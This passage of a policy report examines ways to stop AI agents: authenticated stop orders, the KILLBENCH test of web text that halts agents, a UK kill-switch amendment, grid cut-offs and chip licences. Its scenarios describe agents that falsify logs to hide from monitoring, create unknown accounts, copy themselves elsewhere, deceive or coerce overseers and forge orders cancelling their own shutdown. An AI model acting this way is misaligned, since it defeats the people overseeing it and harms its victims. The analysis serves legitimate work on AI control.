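Giving more parties the right to stop an agent would help in some of those incidents, but an attacker can impersonate each new party. If the developer, the deployer and a public agency could each send stop orders to the holders of all six control points, the holders would have to protect up to 18 sender-recipient pairs against forgery. A forger with an independent 1% chance of fooling each of six holders would have a 5.9% chance of fooling at least one.

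An agent is a poor judge of who is entitled to stop it. The agent that shut itself down and gave its privileges to a stranger had identified its owner "primarily from the display name and conversational tone", according to the researchers Perez quotes. A human employee might have made the same mistake, but could also have phoned the owner to check.

Perez wants authentication to check both who sent a stop order and whether that person may require that stop. In the customer records example, the company's database manager may be entitled to disconnect the databases but has no right to have the developer shut down the model for everyone. A genuine signature on a shutdown order from the manager would prove only who signed it. The recipient also needs to know that the order is unaltered and recent, because an attacker could record a real stop order in March and send it again in June.

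These checks should run outside the agent. Perez argues that the agent should have no say in whether a valid order binds it and no way to disable the mechanism that carries the order out. Even then, someone who steals a signing key can send orders that pass every check. If a stop affects thousands of people, it would be worth the delay to confirm the order by calling back a known number or getting a second signature from someone whose key is stored elsewhere.

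Restart orders need the same protection as stop orders. An attacker who wants to keep a system running can wait for the real stop order and then forge a message cancelling it. Perez found no law or policy specifying who may authorise a restart, so a company receiving such a message would have no official list of authorised people to check it against.

Strict authentication can prevent a necessary stop, because the person nearest the danger may have no credentials. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. If stopping the agent required a password, the child couldn't do it. A physical button on the oven would work better, and a prankster who pressed it would only interrupt one meal. It makes sense to let nearly anyone make a small stop that is easy to reverse, and to require stronger authentication for wider stops.

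### Halting an agent through what it reads

Researchers have also tried to stop agents without holding any of the six control points. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park built KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures whether text on a web page can make a harmful agent halt. A defender would put the text on a website and hope that an agent reading it would obey. This method needs no cooperation from the agent's developer or owner, so it is attractive when the owner is the criminal.

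The benchmark contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including cybercrime, harassment and the collection of personal data. It also has 250 legitimate tasks, to test whether the text stops useful agents as well. The researchers tried four kinds of text: a direct command, a string of characters optimised by computer against one model, a legal warning, and a message that an algorithm had learned by trying it on several models. They tested these on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a version of Qwen with its safety training removed. In one set-up, the agent had standing instructions to ignore any such signal.

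Some agents refuse a harmful request before they reach the text, so the researchers' main measure excludes those trials. It is K/(1 − R), where K is the share of all trials in which the agent halts immediately on first meeting the text and R is the share in which it had already refused. Suppose that in 100 trials an agent refuses 40 requests on its own, halts immediately at the text in 30, halts later in the task in 10 and finishes the other 20. The raw rate is 30%, but the agent met the text in only 60 trials, so the corrected rate is 30/60, or 50%.

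A second measure, the cost per kill, is the fall in the success rate on legitimate tasks divided by K. If the same text cut that rate from 80% to 50%, the cost per kill would be 0.3/0.3, or 1, meaning that the rate would fall by one percentage point for each percentage point of harmful agents halted.

Lee and colleagues found the method unreliable. Halting was probabilistic and depended heavily on the model. All four texts also halted legitimate agents, and the direct command halted them as readily as malicious ones. A real defence would work less well than these results suggest, because the researchers made sure that every agent that had not already refused saw the text. On the open web, an agent might never visit the right page, or its software might discard the text before the model could read it.

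These weaknesses matter less to a saboteur who wants to halt a useful agent, because they can try many pages and need only some of the agents to stop. In the records example, a customer who had put such a text in their own account notes could halt the move when the agent reached that record, leaving the databases half-finished. This is in effect an any-one arrangement in which everybody who can write something the agent reads has a switch, and nobody checks who they are.

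Companies can and should try to make their agents ignore such texts, but criminals can do the same. The method may therefore work best against agents whose owners are honest and took the fewest precautions. A website can keep a harmful agent out more reliably by blocking its connection, which works even if the agent ignores the text.

### Perez's proposal

Perez wants the law to cover both stopping an agent and failing to stop it. He would require a working switch at each control point, give a public agency emergency power over the infrastructure, and give supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence a stop depends on. To limit the damage when a stop fails, he would also require redundant channels, ways to contain and repair the harm, and fallbacks that do not rely on AI.

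A duty to provide a switch at every point would give the employee in the records example a way to stop the agent, and it would give an authority more than one company it could order to do so. The duty alone would not prevent the half-finished move, because each holder could have a perfect switch and still use it at the wrong moment. The firms sharing a deployment would need to agree beforehand on who acts first, who keeps the log and who confirms that the agent has stopped. No instrument that Perez surveyed obliges them to cooperate. The EU Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the help the provider needs to comply, and that contract would be a natural place for a shutdown plan. Perez argues that relying on goodwill would be risky, citing the volunteer coalition that fought the Conficker computer worm and could not compel anyone to act.

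Even a working switch may go unused. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a study finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. Perez also reports 340 incidents in which people didn't use an available stop. A duty to obey orders helps only if whoever gives the orders learns of the danger in time and is willing to act.

The right to evidence addresses that problem, and it might have made the most difference in July. The warning signs were inside OpenAI, where no outside agency could have acted on them. An evaluator with access in June might have asked why agents meant to be isolated were communicating with one another. But OpenAI had the same evidence and missed it, so the evaluator would also have needed the time and skill to notice it.

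The emergency power would fill a gap in H.R. 9917, which gives the secretary no one else to order when a developer refuses to comply or has lost control of its own systems. Under Perez's scheme, the agency could send orders to the firm that runs the servers, and in principle to those that control the chips or the electricity. These are also the least precise places to stop an agent. A cloud operator may not be able to tell which of a customer's programs is the agent, and shutting down everything the customer runs may take the databases down too. The power therefore makes sense as a last resort, after narrower stops have failed or when there is no time to try them. It would also make the agency the most valuable sender for an attacker to impersonate, so its orders would need the strictest checks.

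An emergency order should expire unless the agency renews it with new reasons. The US Clean Air Act, as Perez describes it, lets the regulator issue an emergency order itself when going to court is impracticable, but the order lasts no more than 60 days. A similar limit would have put some pressure on the Commerce Department to justify its ban on Fable 5, although it would not have shortened the 18-day stop. For a model that hospitals use, a limit of one week might be more sensible.

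Letting an order expire is also risky, because a company could wait for it to lapse. If the agent then restarted automatically, it might resend the batch of 50 records before anyone had compared the databases. The legal ban should end when the order does, but the agent should stay off until someone has checked that the system is safe to run and restarts it.

Some harm would continue even after an agent was stopped properly. Perez describes a hypothetical agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants to its own computing. Halting the agent would not restore the water supply immediately, because the plants take days to recover. A similar shutdown happened without AI in September 2026, when a bacterial bloom stopped most of Israel's desalination capacity. A country that relies on desalination needs stored water or another source, regardless of who controls the switch.

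For most businesses the fallback would be more modest. A bank could keep ordinary software that applies fixed rules to payments, and a hospital could keep enough trained staff to triage patients by hand. Both cost money every year and may look wasteful until they are needed. They also have to be independent of the system they replace. If a company's agent fails over to a second agent built on the same model, one stop order can halt both. Security teams face the same risk. Hugging Face relied on AI systems to detect the intrusion in July. If the government withdrew the model a defender relied on for detection, the defender would need another way to notice the next intrusion.

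Fallbacks also make it easier to decide to stop an agent. An official who knows that a hospital can manage for a week without its AI system has less reason to hesitate when the evidence is incomplete, because a mistaken stop would do less harm. Fallbacks also give attackers less to gain, since forging an order to halt a bank's agent achieves little if payments continue. But a fallback that nobody has practised may fail when everyone depends on it, so a company would have to switch its agent off from time to time and work without it.

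## Cutting electricity to data centres

In 2026 a group of British MPs tried to give their government an emergency power much like the one Perez proposes, aimed at data centres. Later that year researchers at Brown University concluded that American officials could not quickly stop an AI system by cutting off its electricity.

### The British amendment

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill extends Britain's cyber-security regulations to data centres, among other businesses. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a clause on "last-resort powers". ControlAI, the campaign group behind *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, helped to prepare the clause, and eleven other MPs sponsored it, including two Conservatives.

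*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would have let ministers write regulations allowing the Secretary of State, in practice probably the technology secretary, to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. It would not have created that power directly. The secretary would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that there was a compromise of an important network, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to it, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

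This trigger is wider than the one in H.R. 9917 in one respect. The AI system need not be acting on its own, so the power would cover criminals using a model that follows their instructions. But the clause has a similar gap for tests, because it applies only to systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. So it probably would not have covered a British data centre hosting the test agents that attacked Hugging Face.

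The regulations would have had to make data centre operators install any equipment an order required, provide secure channels for receiving orders and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. H.R. 9917 has no provisions for secure delivery of orders, emergency exercises or reopening.

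The House of Commons debated the clause with a group of others on 16 June and passed the bill without it, according to Hansard, the official record (*Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). MPs also voted 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy on Britain's reliance on foreign technology (Vaz, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

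In early September, members of the House of Lords called for a kill switch as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Its reason, according to a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would do little if the same systems remained available elsewhere.

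This objection is right about models that run abroad, because an order to a British data centre does not affect a server in Virginia. It is much weaker for an agent attacking British hospitals from rented servers in Manchester. The agent's owner might move it abroad, but that takes time, which the hospitals could use.

On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. An opinion piece by Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. That seems at odds with the September reply, because if Britain can make a foreign company submit to inspection,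 it can presumably also order the company to withdraw a model from British users.

### The six-rung ladder

Colgan and colleagues at Brown studied what American authorities could do about an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They list the responses in order of escalation, with grid disconnection last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Who acts | How it can fail |
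|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and withdrawal of passwords | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
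| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and colocation operators | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

With so many rungs, a complete failure is unlikely if the rungs fail independently of one another. For example, if each of the first five failed one time in five, all five would fail in only about one emergency in 3,000. But Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI adversary could cause several failures itself. It could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, take over the computers that would carry out the order, or send its owner false monitoring data so that nobody saw a problem. That would be a common-cause failure, and the one-in-3,000 estimate would no longer apply.

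Their case for cutting the power rests on an incident smaller than a threat to civilisation, because in an emergency that large officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs the agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their servers. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees.

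The developer can't shut the agent down, because its licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its servers. Withdrawing passwords fails because the agent has used the firm's verified billing relationship to create its own, and nobody has a complete list of them. The agent also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing. H.R. 9917 would probably not help, since a mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from one agent. That leaves the data centre's operator, the network companies and the electricity supply.

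### Why an American power cut would be slow

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. They identify five reasons an order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the hardware, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could be running at sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

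The law is the main obstacle to cutting a data centre's power, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). American electricity rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but the AI agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop", but still think the courts are the realistic route if the firms won't act voluntarily.

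Their broader complaint, that American proposals neglect how anyone would carry out a stop, is fair in the case of H.R. 9917. Sobel's clause was better because it covered equipment, channels and drills, but it left the details to later regulations and didn't mention the electricity supply or generators.

### Data centres that keep running without the grid

American authorities have some plans for taking data centres off the grid, but these are for electricity shortages. Texas passed a law on disconnecting large users when demand is excessive (GCN, *States consider emergency cutoffs as AI strains power grid*). PJM Interconnection, the biggest American grid operator, proposed forcing data centres onto their backup generators when supplies run dangerously low (Slashdot, *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*). Federal regulators rejected PJM's plan in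 October 2026 and left the matter largely to the states (SEJ, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*). The same month, a federal emergency order let a distributor tell large customers to switch to backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

Moving a data centre onto its own generators helps the grid but leaves the computers running. The utility's operators would see the demand disappear and could report a successful disconnection while the AI system kept running. Anyone ordering such a move to stop an AI system would need a separate way to confirm that the servers were off.

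Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia has had large incidents of this kind. In July 2024 a transmission fault caused about 70 data centres to drop off the grid, and in February 2025 about 40 switched to backup generators after another fault, according to *Data center shutdowns spark grid stability fears* (2026). The data centres disconnected to protect their equipment, not because anyone had ordered them to.

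Backup generators can run for a long time if they have fuel. In July 2026 a small off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on diesel for 24 hours after its gas turbines failed, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). That may be long enough for an agent to find another host. Some planned sites will barely depend on the grid, so a utility could do little to stop an agent running there. Occam Edge, a firm that analyses infrastructure risk, was tracking 12 projects that would use on-site power as their main supply, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts.

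To stop the servers, the authorities must therefore also shut down the generators or cut off their fuel, which requires the operator's help or physical control of the site. This makes the sixth rung depend heavily on the fourth. An operator who cooperates can switch off the agent's own servers without involving the utility, but if the operator refuses, the servers may keep running for a day or more after the utility cuts the power. A government that counted the operator and the utility as two independent switches would overestimate its chances of stopping the agent.

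### What else a power cut stops

Suppose the agent in the Brown scenario occupies 10 of the 500 server racks in its building, and the other tenants include a hospital that keeps its records there and a payment company. Cutting all power to the building would also stop the 490 racks the agent doesn't use. If the hospital were one of the agent's victims, the cut would harm an organisation it was supposed to protect.

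A sudden cut also destroys evidence. Servers lose the contents of their working memory when the power goes, including encryption keys and the current state of any program. Investigators would badly need that material because the agent has falsified the firm's logs and nobody knows all the accounts it has created. Those accounts would still work after the cut, and anyone else with the passwords could use them.

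The operator would usually do better to disconnect the agent's racks from the network, copy what is in memory and then switch off only those racks, so that the building's other tenants could carry on. Cutting power to the whole building makes sense mainly when the operator is unwilling or compromised, or when nobody can tell which racks the agent is using.

The government might not want to shut down some sites. DiGangi (2026) reported in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Defense Department has called a gas-powered data centre belonging to the AI company xAI critical to national security. The department revealed that the military had used xAI's model, Grok, to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. Switching off such a site could deprive the military of a model in the middle of an operation, which the Pentagon feared Anthropic might do.

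Disconnecting large data centres can also disturb everyone else's electricity supply, because a grid must keep generation and demand balanced. ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes an incident near Washington in which 3.1 gigawatts of data-centre demand moved to backup power in about 30 seconds. The grid took 11 minutes to settle, and lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago. A utility could reduce that risk by disconnecting sites one at a time, but this would give an agent running at several of them more time to react.

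### Forged and abusive orders

An attacker could use this effect against the grid. The data centres that disconnected in February 2025 had been using 2,000 megawatts, or about 50 each, according to Gadget Review's *What Happens To The Power Grid If Thousands of AI Data Centers*. Mike Bryson, of PJM, worried about a drop of 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. At 50 megawatts per site, that would take 60 to 100 convincing orders carried out at the same moment. The grid recovered from the Washington incident, in which the drop exceeded 3,000 megawatts, so an attacker hoping for a blackout would probably need a larger drop.

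Today a forged order to cut grid power would do little harm to the data centres themselves, because their generators would start and customers might notice nothing. But a disconnection that reliably stopped an AI system would have to shut down the generators too, and that would make a forged order much more harmful.

American law currently has no fast procedure for disconnecting a data centre over its AI, so a utility that received such an order would probably call its lawyers before acting. That check would expose many forged orders, but it would also delay a real one. The secure channels in Sobel's clause would let operators act faster, but a hacker who took over the sending end could reach every data centre connected to it. Criminals and hostile states could exploit that access. A rogue agent could also use it to cancel a shutdown order against itself or send one to the data centre its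 pursuers were using.

Officials could also abuse a genuine power. Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, describe how President Trump directed the Department of Energy to use powers designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. Keeping a power station open is very different from disconnecting a customer, but it shows how broadly a government can interpret "emergency". A president with the power to disconnect data centres could use it to threaten a company that had criticised the administration. This is a practical concern because Judge Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

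Sobel's clause had some protections against abuse. The secretary would have had to report each shutdown order to Parliament within seven days, with reasons, and try to arrange a debate. The regulations could also have let the secretary close a site directly if its operator broke the rules. The High Court could then have cancelled the closure or ordered compensation.

But the wording of that second power did not clearly require an emergency, so a minister might have been able to close a data centre for missing a drill. The clause also provided for telling the operator or provider about the right to go to court, but not for telling customers such as a hospital or payment company renting space in the same building.

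### When there is no single building to switch off

Shutting down a site works only if the authorities know where the agent is running and can act before it moves. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a shutdown as relatively straightforward if the AI system is confined to data centres. But somebody first has to find the hardware, perhaps by tracing an internet address, and the paper says this could be very difficult or effectively impossible.

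Governments can prepare by tracking shipments of AI chips and inspecting data centres, neither of which needs new technology. The paper also suggests that cloud companies check their customers' identities more strictly. That would make it harder for a rogue agent to rent servers under a false name, but would not have helped in the Brown scenario, where the agent worked through its owner's verified account.

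Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. If an agent opened a new site every six hours and each court order took a day, the authorities would have to pursue four orders at a time just to keep the number of sites from growing. Even if the agent stayed at ten known sites and each power cut had an independent 90% chance of working, all ten cuts would succeed only 35% of the time.

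An authority may still have a single off-switch when training is spread across several buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between two arrangements. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates computers at several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. An authority might need several utilities to cut the power, but it could instead send one order to the company. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the computers and no central body coordinates them.

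A fully decentralised network would have nobody to receive a stop order. Its computers would communicate directly with one another, and if some failed, the rest would reorganise, continue and accept replacements. Disconnecting one data centre would slow the work but not end it. Newer training methods have made such networks more practical by reducing how much the computers need to communicate, often by a factor of 500.

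Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training network had yet become fully decentralised. Start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, using computers on different continents, but these models did worse on tests than others of similar size. A rogue agent would only need to run a finished model, which is a different technical problem, but developers were working on decentralised ways to do that too.

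Publishing a model's weights does not immediately put it beyond the reach of a site shutdown. Kryś and colleagues point out that running such models at scale takes specialised computers, usually in large clusters that most people cannot afford. Authorities can look for those clusters, but they would find it much harder to shut down a capable model small enough to run on home computers, especially if an agent had broken into thousands of them.

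*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says it is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread that widely. It suggests research into switching off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using cyberweapons. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) also examines electromagnetic pulses, along with a global internet shutdown. Measures on that scale would also disable much of what people need to coordinate a response and treat the injured.

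## Off-switches built into AI chips

A switch inside each AI chip would do far less damage than an electromagnetic pulse or a blackout, and it could stop a computer that nobody can find. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. In the proposed designs, a chip therefore stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run.

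Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed this kind of permission, an operating licence, for AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A security module on each data-centre chip would stop the chip from operating without an up-to-date licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The report compares this to the product licence that unlocks paid software.

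### How a chip checks its licence

The licence relies on a digital signature. Whoever issues licences holds a private key, a secret number that can sign messages. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. Petrie would wire the public key permanently into the circuit during manufacture, so a thief who took the chip apart would find nothing to sign licences with. The chip then gets its permission in five steps:

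1. A circuit on the chip generates a long random number that it will use only once, called a nonce.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to the issuer.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When none is left, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work.

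The 128-bit random number prevents an owner from using one licence twice. Petrie estimates the chance of a new number matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 1 in 10²⁵.

A single checking circuit would be an obvious target, so Petrie proposes scattering thousands of them across the chip. Each of these "security blocks" would keep its own allowance and control a small but essential task, such as addition or routing data. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking those tasks. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

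Spreading the check out this way makes missed stops rarer but false stops more common, because a fault in any one block can spoil the whole chip's results. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, about 1% of chips would have at least one bad block. Petrie accepts that flaws could block legitimate use, but expects the methods chip designers already use for other components to keep the risk down.

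The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip needs a new licence after every restart. If authorities managed to cut a data centre's power even briefly, its chips would stay disabled until the issuer approved them again. The same would happen to an honest operator whose building lost power while the issuer was offline.

A lapsed licence can slow a chip instead of halting it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme that cuts the chip to 1% of its normal performance. A smuggler with 10,000 such chips would be left with the computing power of 100. A hospital could still save its work and finish a few urgent jobs, which is much closer to a safe state than having the chip start making errors in the middle of a calculation.

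Chip licences could also be more precise than a power cut. If a rogue agent occupied 10 of a building's 500 racks, the issuer could refuse licences to the chips in those 10 racks without affecting the other tenants. But in Petrie's main design the random number does not identify the chip that generated it, so the issuer would need some other proof of which chip each request was for. Without that proof, a respectable company with 1,000 chips of its own could also request licences for a smuggler's chips.

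The licence does not control what a chip computes, either. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular model weights or approved workloads.

### What exists and what is only a design

Petrie's paper describes a design, and nobody has made an AI chip with these blocks in it. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and classed off-switches and remote disabling as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also gives controls inside the chip its lowest grade for readiness. According to the same paper, data-centre controls face no technological obstacle, so a switch inside the chip may not add much where inspectors can enter the data centre.

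Many of the parts already exist. According to Ansari, the H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture and checks that its firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, carries a valid signature. Intel has offered Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them. Fist (2024) reports that in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a start-up, used the security module of an Intel processor to show how a cryptographic scheme could restrict unauthorised use of an AI model.

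These features mostly protect an owner from outsiders. An off-switch has to work against the owner, who has the chip on a bench and as much time as they like. Ansari cites RAND's finding that the H100's protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that runs most AI models.)

A firmware update would be the quickest way to add an off-switch. Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), estimated that existing chips with fairly common security features could support licences within a year, and noted that the H100 appeared to have them. A well-equipped attacker could defeat a firmware check by physical means, though perhaps not reliably on thousands of chips.

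Hardware would take much longer. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the security module robust enough, and Ansari allows another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If the firms had started in January 2027, the new chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Older chips would still be running without a hardware switch.

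Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough. A block that small could be vulnerable to an attacker who measures its power use or disturbs its voltage at the right moment, and defences against those attacks take up space. A state laboratory could also edit the circuits of individual chips, but it could hardly do this to thousands of them. The greater danger from a state is a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run. To counter this, Petrie proposes taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips.

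### Who holds the signing key

The whole scheme depends on the private key used to sign licences. Because these chips stop by default, someone who steals a copy of the key can cause missed stops, by signing licences that keep chips running after the issuer has refused them, but cannot use it to stop anyone's chips. To cause a false stop, an attacker has to destroy the key, cut off the issuer or persuade the issuer to refuse a licence. If every copy of the key were lost, every chip that relied on it would stop for good once its allowance ran out.

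Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each one makes loss less likely and gives a thief another place to try.

| | One government key | The manufacturer's key | Five holders, three of whom must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The thief can license any chip | The thief can license any of that company's chips | The thief needs three keys |
| Coercion | The government's own leaders can dictate who gets a licence | Any government with power over the company can try | Somebody has to pressure three holders |
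| Refusal to sign | One agency can stop every chip | One company can stop every chip it has made | Two refusals change nothing, but three stop every chip |
| Loss | Every chip stops permanently | All of that company's chips stop permanently | Two lost keys do no harm, but a third stops every chip |

A single government key would be the most powerful shutdown channel anyone has proposed for AI. The agency holding it could stop chips, including those in other countries, without needing a developer, cloud company or utility to carry out its decision. In June the Commerce Department took two models away from the world's users, and with this key it could disable the hardware as well. A government could also use the key to punish a company it disliked, as Judge Lin found the Trump administration had punished Anthropic. Ansari notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model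 for AI treaties, works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off their nuclear facilities remotely.

A manufacturer already has to sign its chips' firmware, so it has some experience guarding keys. It also has a commercial reason to keep its customers' chips running, so it is less likely to stop them wrongly, but also less likely to refuse a large customer a licence. Governments could also put it under conflicting pressure. Washington could order Nvidia to refuse a licence while Beijing threatened its sales if it complied. A manufacturer's keys can also be stolen, as in 2022, when the hacking group Lapsus$ took two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates. Other criminals soon used them to make malware look genuine.

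Recovering from the theft of a private key would be difficult under either arrangement. Wiring the matching public key into the chip prevents anyone from tampering with it, but also prevents the issuer from replacing it. Unless the chips carried a spare public key, the stolen private key would work for as long as the chips did. Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch of chips, so that one theft would expose only one batch.

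Requiring approval from a quorum makes theft and coercion harder. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses a version for training. As Ansari summarises it, a training run would go ahead only if all the required parties had signed for it cryptographically, much like the rule that two people must agree to launch a nuclear weapon. This would not help with a finished model, which needs no more training. Petrie and other researchers have extended the idea to operating licences, which all or a majority of a chosen set of governments would have to approve. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how an added processor that produces verifiable claims about a chip's behaviour could support international agreements.

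If all the governments must sign, any one of them can stop every chip by refusing, and losing a single key would stop them all permanently. Requiring a majority, such as three of five, avoids both problems. The signatories would still have to decide what to do about a key holder who does not answer, since in a stop-by-default system silence has the same effect as a refusal. Ansari lists this among the unsolved problems, along with how to choose the signatories and manage their keys, and rates multiparty control "speculative", the lowest of the four categories. If the keys were wired into the chips, a country that left the agreement would keep a key that existing chips recognised.

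The holders have to be independent of one another as well as numerous. Five American companies would count as five holders, but one act of Congress could compel them all. Five governments would be much harder to coerce, but also much harder to persuade. An American president who wanted to stop a dangerous system by withholding licences would need two other governments to withhold them too.

Software would have to sign the licences, because there would be too many for officials to check individually. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips have a thousand blocks each and every block needs two licences a day, which requires two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. The software would sign for every chip on an approved list, and people would decide only which chips were on it. Petrie leaves those decisions outside the scope of the paper, but they are a weak point. An attacker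 who got into the records and marked a hospital's chips as smuggled could cause a false stop without touching the key. A quorum would prevent this only if the key holders kept separate records, because one false entry in a shared registry would mislead all five.

### How long a licence should last

Suppose every licence lasts L days, chips renew only when their licences expire, and the expiry dates are evenly spread. If the issuer refuses all renewals, chips stop after L/2 days on average, and the last one stops after L days. If the issuer is out of action for d days, chips whose licences expire in that period can't renew them, so a share d/L of the chips stops.

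| Licence length | Average time to stop after a refusal | Chips stopped by a two-day outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 100% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 29% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 7% |

If a licence lasts L and an outage lasts d, where d is shorter than L, chips that are refused a new licence stop after L/2 on average, and the outage stops a share d/L of all chips. The product of the two is d/2 whatever the licence length, so halving the licence makes refusals work twice as fast but doubles the share of chips lost in an outage.

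Renewing early improves the trade-off considerably. Suppose chips on seven-day licences renew when two days remain, which resets them to seven. They then always have between two and seven days left, so a two-day outage stops no chips instead of 29%, and a three-day outage stops 20% instead of 43%. The average time to stop after a refusal rises from 3.5 days to 4.5, but most issuers would probably accept that because the longest wait is still seven days.

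Two features of Petrie's design complicate these figures. Any chip that restarts during an outage stops at once, because its allowance resets to zero. The allowance also counts operations, not days, so a seven-day licence would last two weeks on a chip running at half speed. An owner who expected to be refused a new licence could slow the chips down to keep them running longer.

Longer licences give people time to correct a mistake. The June ban on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. If the issuer had refused chip licences for that long, every chip on a seven-day licence would have stopped, but only 60% of those on thirty-day licences. Longer licences also protect against an attacker who keeps the issuer offline. With seven-day licences, the attacker would need a week to stop the whole fleet, and Petrie suggests using that time to deliver licences by satellite link or on storage devices carried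 by hand.

None of these periods is short enough for an emergency like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for several days. The chip Mark Nitzberg described to Hall, which needs a message every minute, would stop in 30 seconds on average, but a one-minute interruption would stop every such chip in the world. Licences lasting days or weeks make more sense as a backstop for chips smuggled abroad or hidden from inspectors. A cooperative data centre operator can halt the servers in minutes.

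### Nvidia's case against any kill switch

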